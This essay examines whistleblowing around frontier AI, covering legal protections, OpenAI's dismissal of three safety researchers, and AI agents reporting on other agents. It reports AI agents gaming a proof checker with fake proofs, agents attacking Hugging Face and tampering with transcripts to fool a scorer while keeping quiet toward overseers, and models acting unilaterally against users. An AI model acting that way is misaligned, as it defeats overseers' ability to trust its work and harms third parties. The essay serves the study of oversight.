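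The Act also protects only a narrow group. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but an engineer who noticed that colleagues were skipping tests might not, because assessing risk is not her job. She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reported illegal conduct. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

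The EU's rules cover more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch think people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen, so they consider such deadlines important. Both have advised on the EU channel, and Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so neither is neutral. An employee in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

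New York Attorney General Letitia James can already act on tips about poor data security or hacking, according to Mondaq. From January 1, 2027, she will also be able to enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than most in that it covers dangers to public health and safety as well as illegal conduct.

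None of the three American routes protects an employee who goes to a newspaper or an outside research group. If the two OpenAI employees had a risk-assessment role and reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe, SB 53 might have protected their e-mails to executives, but not what they told The New York Times. Bullock and Arnold see this limit as a compromise with companies' interest in keeping trade secrets. The compromise works only if the attorney general or the federal government has people who can understand a technical report and act on it.

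### The dismissals at OpenAI

The limits of these protections mattered in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. During the summer, some people at AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni said that, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal,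 he gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research.

On September 1, The Information published a story about the technique behind GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected that Greenblatt had passed on secrets. They called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

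The researchers believe that OpenAI was punishing them for raising safety concerns or for working closely with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's only explanation was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and when she opened one sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

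Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the first reports with "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." He later led the letter from the 20 House Democrats, who asked what exactly the researchers had shared, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns. They wanted answers by November 13.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. The company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. It did not say what the further breach was, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street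 Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the e-mail itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, but he says it really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. A company's record is relevant evidence, but it cannot establish what happened in September 2026. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for saying little.

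Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules and also been quicker to investigate or punish people who criticised it. A reviewer could test this by checking whether OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work the same way, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence needed. The disappearing messages make the matter harder to settle, because the deleted chats might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's suspicions. Korbak defends the use of disappearing messages as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

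If the researchers could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But an employee who argues for an industry agreement on model design has not necessarily reported a specific danger. Ganz and Koch also recommend presuming retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as some California law already does. Balesni's proposal dates from August, so it would fall within that period if it counted as a protected report.

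In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers warned that the dismissals would discourage others from speaking. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining staff do not know what the three did wrong and so cannot be sure of avoiding it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations. Anthropic has published a simpler rule, under which staff should share information with METR's researchers except in listed categories such as model architectures.

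### Why employees stay silent

An employer can punish a whistleblower only if it can guess who she is, and an official who acts on her report may reveal her identity. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an employee sees whether a manager is breaking the rules and can send a report to a principal, who cannot verify it without intervening. The manager never sees the report, but he sees whether the principal intervenes and can threaten in advance to punish the employee if that happens.

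Suppose that a regulator oversees 1,000 sites and receives reports about 50 of them, or 5%. If it inspects those 50 and no others, an inspection proves to the manager that someone has reported him. If it also inspects 20% of the other 950 sites at random, it makes 190 more visits. The probability that an inspected site was the subject of a report is then

50 / (50 + 190) ≈ 21%.

If any of five employees at the site could equally well have made the report, the manager's suspicion of each one falls from 20% to about 4%. The Yongzheng Emperor gained a similar advantage by questioning two officials in a province without revealing which had written to him.

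A ruthless manager could still punish the employee after every inspection, whatever the odds. Let R be the harm that retaliation does to her and b the value she places on having reported. The regulator inspects with probability a after a report and s without one. She will report only if

b > (a − s) × R,

because she risks retaliation at rate s even if she keeps quiet. With b = 5 and R = 10, she stays silent when the regulator inspects every reported site and no others, since reporting costs her 10. Random inspections of 20% of the other sites reduce the cost to 8, which is still too much. If the regulator also follows up only 60% of reports, the cost falls to 4 and she reports.

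Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore concluded that a principal who responds too readily to reports may stop receiving them. Responding less readily is uncomfortable when a report concerns a danger to life, because it means ignoring some true warnings. In the example, the regulator could get the same effect by inspecting every reported site and 60% of the rest. If the number of reports stayed at 50, that would take 620 inspections, compared with 220 under the other policy.

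The model also implies that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of good conduct, since a manager who intimidates everyone will draw as few complaints as one who follows the rules. A regulator can distinguish the two by increasing random inspections. If reports then become more common, fear was probably keeping people quiet.

There are only a handful of leading AI companies, and their secrets are often known only to small teams, so an inspector who asks about one cancelled test will expose the person who reported it, even if the inspector arrives on a random date. A safer approach is to request the same broad set of records on every visit, such as a list of all planned tests and their results, and look for the reported problem there. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could protect informants this way if they made such requests routinely. But a company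 that controls the evaluators' access could also use that control to find out what interests them.

### Deniable reports

A survey can similarly protect people by deliberately recording some false reports. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau and colleagues tested this with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They phoned workers and asked whether their managers had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of the "no" answers as "yes", and the interviewers explained this in advance. A manager who saw a complaint in the data could not know whether the worker had made it.

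Offering workers deniability roughly quadrupled reports of physical and sexual harassment, which fewer than 2% of workers had reported when asked directly. Reports of threats rose by nearly half. These increases exclude the false complaints that the survey added to create deniability. Other methods, such as spending more time building rapport with the workers, had smaller effects. The researchers could not verify each answer, so some of the additional complaints may have been untrue, but it is hard to see why many workers would invent harassment only when they had deniability.

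The correction is simple. Suppose that the survey changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and that 24% of the recorded answers are "yes". If t is the true share, then

t + 0.20 × (1 − t) = 0.24,

so t is 5%. Only about 21% of the recorded complaints are genuine, the same proportion as in the inspection example, and yet the principal learns how common the problem is.

An AI company or its regulator could use this method to ask employees whether a manager had told them to skip a required test. In a survey of 1,000 people, an estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. For a team of 20, the margin would be more than 20 points, which is too large to identify the team responsible. A board could use the results to learn that a problem existed and to justify an ordinary investigation, but nobody could fairly discipline a manager based on one recorded complaint.

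### False and mistaken tips

Most whistleblower laws protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong. Employees often see only part of a situation. For example, someone who discovered an OpenAI evaluation without a monitor could honestly report a violation without knowing that the model was exempt from monitoring. If the law protected only people who were right, employees would have to investigate the company before reporting a violation, and might break company rules in the process.

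Knowingly false reports receive no such protection, and the EU requires its member states to penalise them. Ganz and Koch still argue that the law should ignore a whistleblower's motive. An employee who resents a manager may have a genuine document, and employers often point to mixed motives to defeat valid claims. The motive is a reason to check the evidence more carefully. The CIA trusted Curveball because his technical detail was convincing, and a tip about AI training could mislead an investigator in the same way.

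Language models make such detail easy to produce. Suppose an office receives 500 tips a month, 50 of them genuine, and can investigate 100 chosen at random. About ten of those will be genuine. If false tips written by AI raise the total to 5,000, only about one will be. Individuals can already send thousands of tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 25,000 in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

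The office could rank tips by whether they contain something it can check and an outsider would not know, such as the name of an unpublished test and the date it was due to run. This makes more sense than rejecting every tip that appears to be AI-written, because an honest employee might use a language model to disguise her writing style or to write in a second language. She would be unwise to use her employer's model, since the employer could keep a copy. Ranking tips this way isn't foolproof, because Leslie White was able to get details by telephone that only insiders should have known.

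### Paying for tips

The SEC also pays whistleblowers whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold, who regard the programme as highly successful. That averages about $5 million each, though a few very large awards raise the average considerably. One award in 2023 was nearly $279 million, about an eighth of the total.

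These totals show that the SEC found many tips useful enough to pay for, but not how many of the whistleblowers would have come forward without payment. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) provides better evidence. Among the frauds it examined, employees had exposed 41% of those in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, although health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards.

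Money might matter partly because AI employees could lose so much by reporting. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer who expected to lose one year's pay would need at least an 11% chance of an average SEC award of $5 million to break even. If she expected to lose three years' pay, she would need a chance of about one in three. Foreign employees could also lose the right to stay in the United States.

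The main objection to rewards is that they attract people who want the money. British financial regulators advised against them in 2014, partly because they saw no evidence that rewards would produce more or better reports. An employee might also delay reporting while a fraud grows, since larger penalties bring larger awards, or go straight to the regulator when a manager could have fixed the problem the same day. Some thief-takers invented crimes to collect rewards, and their own testimony could convict a man. Rewards are safer when someone else will check the lead. An SEC tip, for example, normally leads investigators to accounts and e-mails that exist whether or not the whistleblower is honest.

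The SEC's formula would not work well for AI safety, because it pays whistleblowers a share of a penalty, and many of the dangers that worry AI employees are not illegal. An employee who prevented a catastrophe by reporting a legal but reckless test would receive nothing. A government could pay fixed sums for such reports, but officials would then have to judge how much harm each report had prevented. Ganz and Koch propose that employees who suffer retaliation recover their lost equity, twice their lost wages and their legal costs. This would remove much of the financial risk of telling the truth while giving little to someone who invented a story. Employees would still have to manage without the money until they won their cases.

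## AI agents that report on other agents

An AI agent has no salary, equity or visa to lose, so most of what keeps human employees quiet does not apply to it. It may also see misconduct that no employee would, because it reads other agents' messages and files while it works. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment in which AI agents reported others for cheating without being asked. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators found no agent that had told a person.

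### The DeepMind experiment

DeepMind's paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* appeared on September 3, according to The Indian Express. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports that the paper's six researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate, not whether they would cheat. They ran 100 copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, each with its own mathematical persona and isolated workspace, and asked them to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

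The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. They also had a feedback tool for reporting bugs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected", but only a fairly simple automatic checker enforced the ban. Once the checker accepted a proof, it closed the problem to everyone else, so the agents were competing to finish first even though the researchers had told them to collaborate.

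The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw that made the checker accept worthless proofs. Other agents saw the accepted proofs in the library and copied the method, and some passed it on in private messages. Within about 27 minutes of the discovery, they had falsely "solved" the other 34 problems. These included the Jacobian conjecture, a famous algebra problem from 1939, according to Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen*. The remaining problems were presumably harder, yet the agents got through them about twice as fast as the first 37, which someone watching the totals could have noticed without reading the proofs.

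*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that nine agents cheated and another five joined them after first following the rules. The researchers classed 24 as whistleblowers, and the other 62 never noticed the cheating. An agent called prover-beta found the trick in the library after losing a difficult problem to another agent. It sent private warnings, filed bug reports and stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity. Another, prover-rho, tested the flaw to confirm that false proofs could pass, warned everyone on the public board, filed a bug report and left. Other agents audited suspicious proofs, and some argued that the cheats should lose their credit. Several proposed repairs to the checker that would have fixed the flaw, not just blocked the known ways of using it.

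The bug tool was the closest thing the objecting agents had to a hotline, and according to Cadena 3, they turned to it when their other warnings drew too little attention. No person was reading the bug reports as they came in. The objectors could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, so the cheating continued until no problems were left.

### What a single run can show

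The experiment is good evidence that copies of a recent model can recognise cheating, check their suspicions and report it without being told to, but much weaker evidence of how often they would. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 (63%) objected. If each had decided independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 77%.

The 38 agents probably did not decide independently. Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* quotes Davide Paglieri, the paper's lead author, as saying that after one agent publicly reported the cheating, more and more joined the "resistance". If one message set off most of the others, the run is closer to one observation than to 38 independent ones. In a second run, the first agent to find the flaw might report it, or no agent might report it.

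Conditions also favoured reporting. The instructions named the offence, and any agent could test a suspicious proof in its own workspace, so it could be nearly certain before accusing another agent. Honest agents had something to gain from reporting, because the cheats were taking problems that they wanted to solve themselves. This does not make their reports wrong, but the run does not show whether agents would report misconduct that helped them.

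### Silence during the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face stood to benefit from each other's misconduct. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. George Ingebretsen, quoted by Cadena 3, puts the number that considered it at five or six, about 0.5%.

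| | DeepMind experiment | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | About 1,200 on the message board |
| Took part in the misconduct | 14 | About 700 in the attack |
| Objected | 24, at least two of which filed bug reports | A handful considered telling OpenAI; none did |
| Effect on other agents | Took problems away from them | Promised to help them pass their own tests |

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong but let the others' behaviour persuade them to go along with it. One reasoned that hacking outside companies was beyond its task, then concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but this did not warn anyone. Another proposed using stolen access to contact a real person, then dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as "social engineering". It is unclear whether the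 message would have been a warning.

METR found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that they tampered with transcripts to fool the automatic scorer. The agents' silence was therefore not part of a general plan to deceive people. They asked each other what was allowed, and may not have thought of OpenAI's staff as people to consult.

Several differences could explain why DeepMind's agents behaved better. These agents came from another company, had a tool for reporting faults and lost something when others cheated. An OpenAI agent that reported the message board would also have revealed its own use of the board. One case of each kind is not enough to show which difference mattered most.

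DeepMind's researchers argue that agents without a legitimate way to communicate will set up hidden channels, and that developers should provide attractive channels that people can audit and monitor. Their experiment does not test this, because it had no version without such channels, and the cheating spread through the approved ones. Still, the approved channels left a record of who had cheated and who had objected, and OpenAI could have stopped its own test much sooner if it had been watching such a record.

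### When models report people

More research exists on whether AI agents report the people they work for. In 2025, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman described tests in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the press or regulators, or locked users out of a system, when it saw serious wrongdoing. The model had tools that let it act and instructions that urged it to take initiative. Dubach points out in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* that many people misunderstood these conditions and took the results as a warning about ordinary use. Other companies' models behave similarly. Simon Willison gave a range of models evidence of fraud and an e-mail tool, and found that "they pretty much all will" report it.

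*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) studied whistleblowing more systematically. It gave agents ordinary work in realistic, staged cases of misconduct and recorded whether they told an outside party, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate of reporting varied widely between model families. Telling agents to act morally raised it substantially. More complex tasks lowered it, as did additional tools and a detailed workflow, which gave agents more obvious options than reporting.

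These results fit the silence of OpenAI's agents fairly well, since those agents had very hard tasks and many other things to try. The results also suggest that reporting depends heavily on the instructions, so a developer could probably make it more or less common with a sentence in the prompt. But the tests differ from the intrusion in an important way, because the agents in them discovered someone else's misconduct, while most of those on OpenAI's message board would have had to report something they were doing themselves.

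The researchers also checked whether the models suspected a test, by questioning them and examining their internal activity. They found less suspicion than in comparable earlier work. This makes the results more credible, though the models may still have suspected a test some of the time.

### Hotlines for agents

Two hotlines where AI agents can report other agents opened in mid-September, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, created the AI Contact Hotline for agents whose environments let them open web pages but not send anything. Such an agent can write its report into the web address it requests, and the returned page can contain a reply. The second hotline, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access, which can file a report with a one-line command and choose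 to make it public. Both also accept reports from people.

Greenblatt's hotline relies on the same gap that let agents post on the abandoned German wiki. A developer who closes the gap to stop agents from sending messages out will also cut off the hotline. Many developers should close it anyway, because an agent that can report misconduct to a stranger can also leak a customer's files. They could run a similar internal hotline that sends reports to their own security team. But that would not help if the company ignored the reports, as some OpenAI employees say OpenAI ignored theirs.

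*Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations*, an article on the French site Developpez, warns that rogue agents could learn to recognise reports to a hotline and block their peers' access to it. Regular test reports would reveal a blocked hotline, just as test alerts would have revealed the silenced monitor at OpenAI. Agents' unwillingness to report is harder to fix. The few OpenAI agents that thought of raising the alarm decided against it, and a hotline would have helped only if they decided that because they didn't have one.

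### Checking a message from an agent

The security expert Bruce Schneier has received two e-mails from a sender that claimed to be an autonomous copy of Claude. The sender wrote that it had a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn this into $10. Schneier calls the messages "vaguely coherent" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Anyone could look up the wallet's balance in a public ledger, but a match would show only that the sender knew about the wallet, so a person could still have written the e-mail.

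A recipient first needs to know which agent sent a message. This was also a problem for the agents on OpenAI's message board, where one accidentally posted under another's name on July 13 and triggered an action it had not intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 that published keys for this purpose and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but not who the holder was, because the agents had made the keys themselves and nobody had vouched for them. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

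A developer could solve the first problem by issuing a signing key to each agent at the start of its run and keeping a register of the keys. A hotline could then confirm that a report came from a particular run at a particular company. The signature would not show whether the accusation was true, so the report would also need details that the recipient could compare with records, such as the time of the event and the names of the files and agents involved. METR traced nearly every message in its sample to a transcript in this way.

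Outsiders usually can't verify one agent's report about another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing incident reporting systems rely mainly on public data, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browsing history. Without such records, an independent hotline can pass a report to the company or a regulator but can seldom determine whether it is true.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists an incident only if it can retrieve a source with a sentence confirming what happened, and it quarantines the rest. This rule is sensible for a public list, but a hotline that followed it would set aside its most useful reports, which are about things nobody has published yet. A hotline would do better to check the logs when it receives an unverified report.

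The company that runs the agents can test whether an accusation depends on the evidence. It can restart the reporting agent from just before the report, remove the suspicious file or message, and see whether the agent still makes the accusation. If it accuses the other agent in 45 of 50 reruns with the evidence and in 40 of 50 without it, the evidence has little effect on whether it makes the accusation.

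### The case for AI informants

The best argument for AI informants is that a large group needs only one. Suppose that each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had a 0.25% chance of alerting a person, and that they decided independently. The chance of at least one warning would have been

1 − 0.9975^1200 ≈ 95%.

A very slight willingness to report could therefore have exposed the attack while it was happening. It could also deter misconduct, because an agent that needs help from hundreds of others could not count on all of them to keep quiet. Provincial governors in Qing China had a similar reason to be careful, because their colleagues might report them.

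Informants can also be fast. In the DeepMind experiment, the agents used up 34 problems in less than half an hour, much too quickly for a daily human review to keep up. An agent that can explain what is wrong, as prover-rho did, also saves the reviewer from working it out from thousands of log entries.

### Objections and replies

Agents will sometimes accuse others falsely. In a large company, even a low rate of baseless reports would produce many false alarms, as it does with monitors, and a malicious agent could flood a hotline on purpose. But a false report about an AI agent does less harm than one about a person, since the company can pause the agent, read its log and let it continue. Developers can also discourage weak accusations in training. Suppose that a report earns 1 point if investigators confirm it and costs 0.25 points if they reject it. An agent that thinks an accusation has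 probability q of being right gains from making it only when

q > 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 20%.

Raising the deduction to 1 point would raise the threshold to 50%. The investigators must judge reports by the logs, because rewarding reports for sounding convincing would train agents to be persuasive rather than accurate.

An honest informant could also be misled by planted evidence. On a board where agents can post under any name, one agent can make another look guilty. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. This is a good reason not to punish an agent based on messages alone, but less of a reason to ignore the informant. In the cases METR found, preparing the false entries left visible traces in the same transcripts, so an investigator with the full log had a fair chance of discovering them. A separate record that agents cannot alter would improve that chance.

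Copies of one model may share blind spots, which would invalidate the calculation about 1,200 agents. If they reasoned so similarly that the group made only ten independent decisions, the chance of a warning would fall from 95% to about 2.5%. Even the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that only read the transcripts for METR tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to think these copies would sabotage the investigation, but that he expects this will probably change.

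DeepMind's 100 agents all ran on the same model, yet some cheated and others objected, so identical models do not always act alike. A company that wants independent informants should still include models from other developers, and give some of the informants no task of their own to pass. This would make the informants more independent, but not completely, because models from different companies can also make the same mistakes.

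Another worry is that agents would report on their users. Futurism describes the anger after OpenAI admitted that it passes some chats to the police. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and could lose confidentiality if AI systems reported such queries. In that case the company does the reporting, but an agent with access to a hotline could report users on its own judgement. Even a report about another agent may contain the user's documents.

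Developers can limit this by allowing agents to report only other agents' conduct, sending reports first to the organisation that runs the agents, and removing personal data before anyone else sees the reports. A person should have to approve public reports, which agenthotline.ai allows. The drawback of these limits is that they protect a user who orders an agent to commit fraud as well as a lawyer who asks about fraud. For now the limits seem justified, because agents often see only part of a situation, and an agent that wrongly reports its user to the police can do serious harm before anyone checks.

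Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects to using AI agents to report on other agents. He told TechCrunch, according to RBC-Ukraine, that training AI systems to watch each other constantly risks creating automated surveillance, and that developers should instead teach them good models of collective behaviour and cooperation. Agents might also withhold partial results or not ask for help in order to avoid being accused, which would make them less useful.

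The agents on OpenAI's message board cooperated very well. They shared files, took on risks for each other and joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Cooperation needs some limit on what agents will help with. DeepMind's objecting agents warned others and offered repairs as well as complaining, which suggests that reporting can be part of cooperation. DeepMind's researchers propose graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences. If an agent lost only its credit for one problem after a first confirmed offence, its peers could report it without ending their work together.
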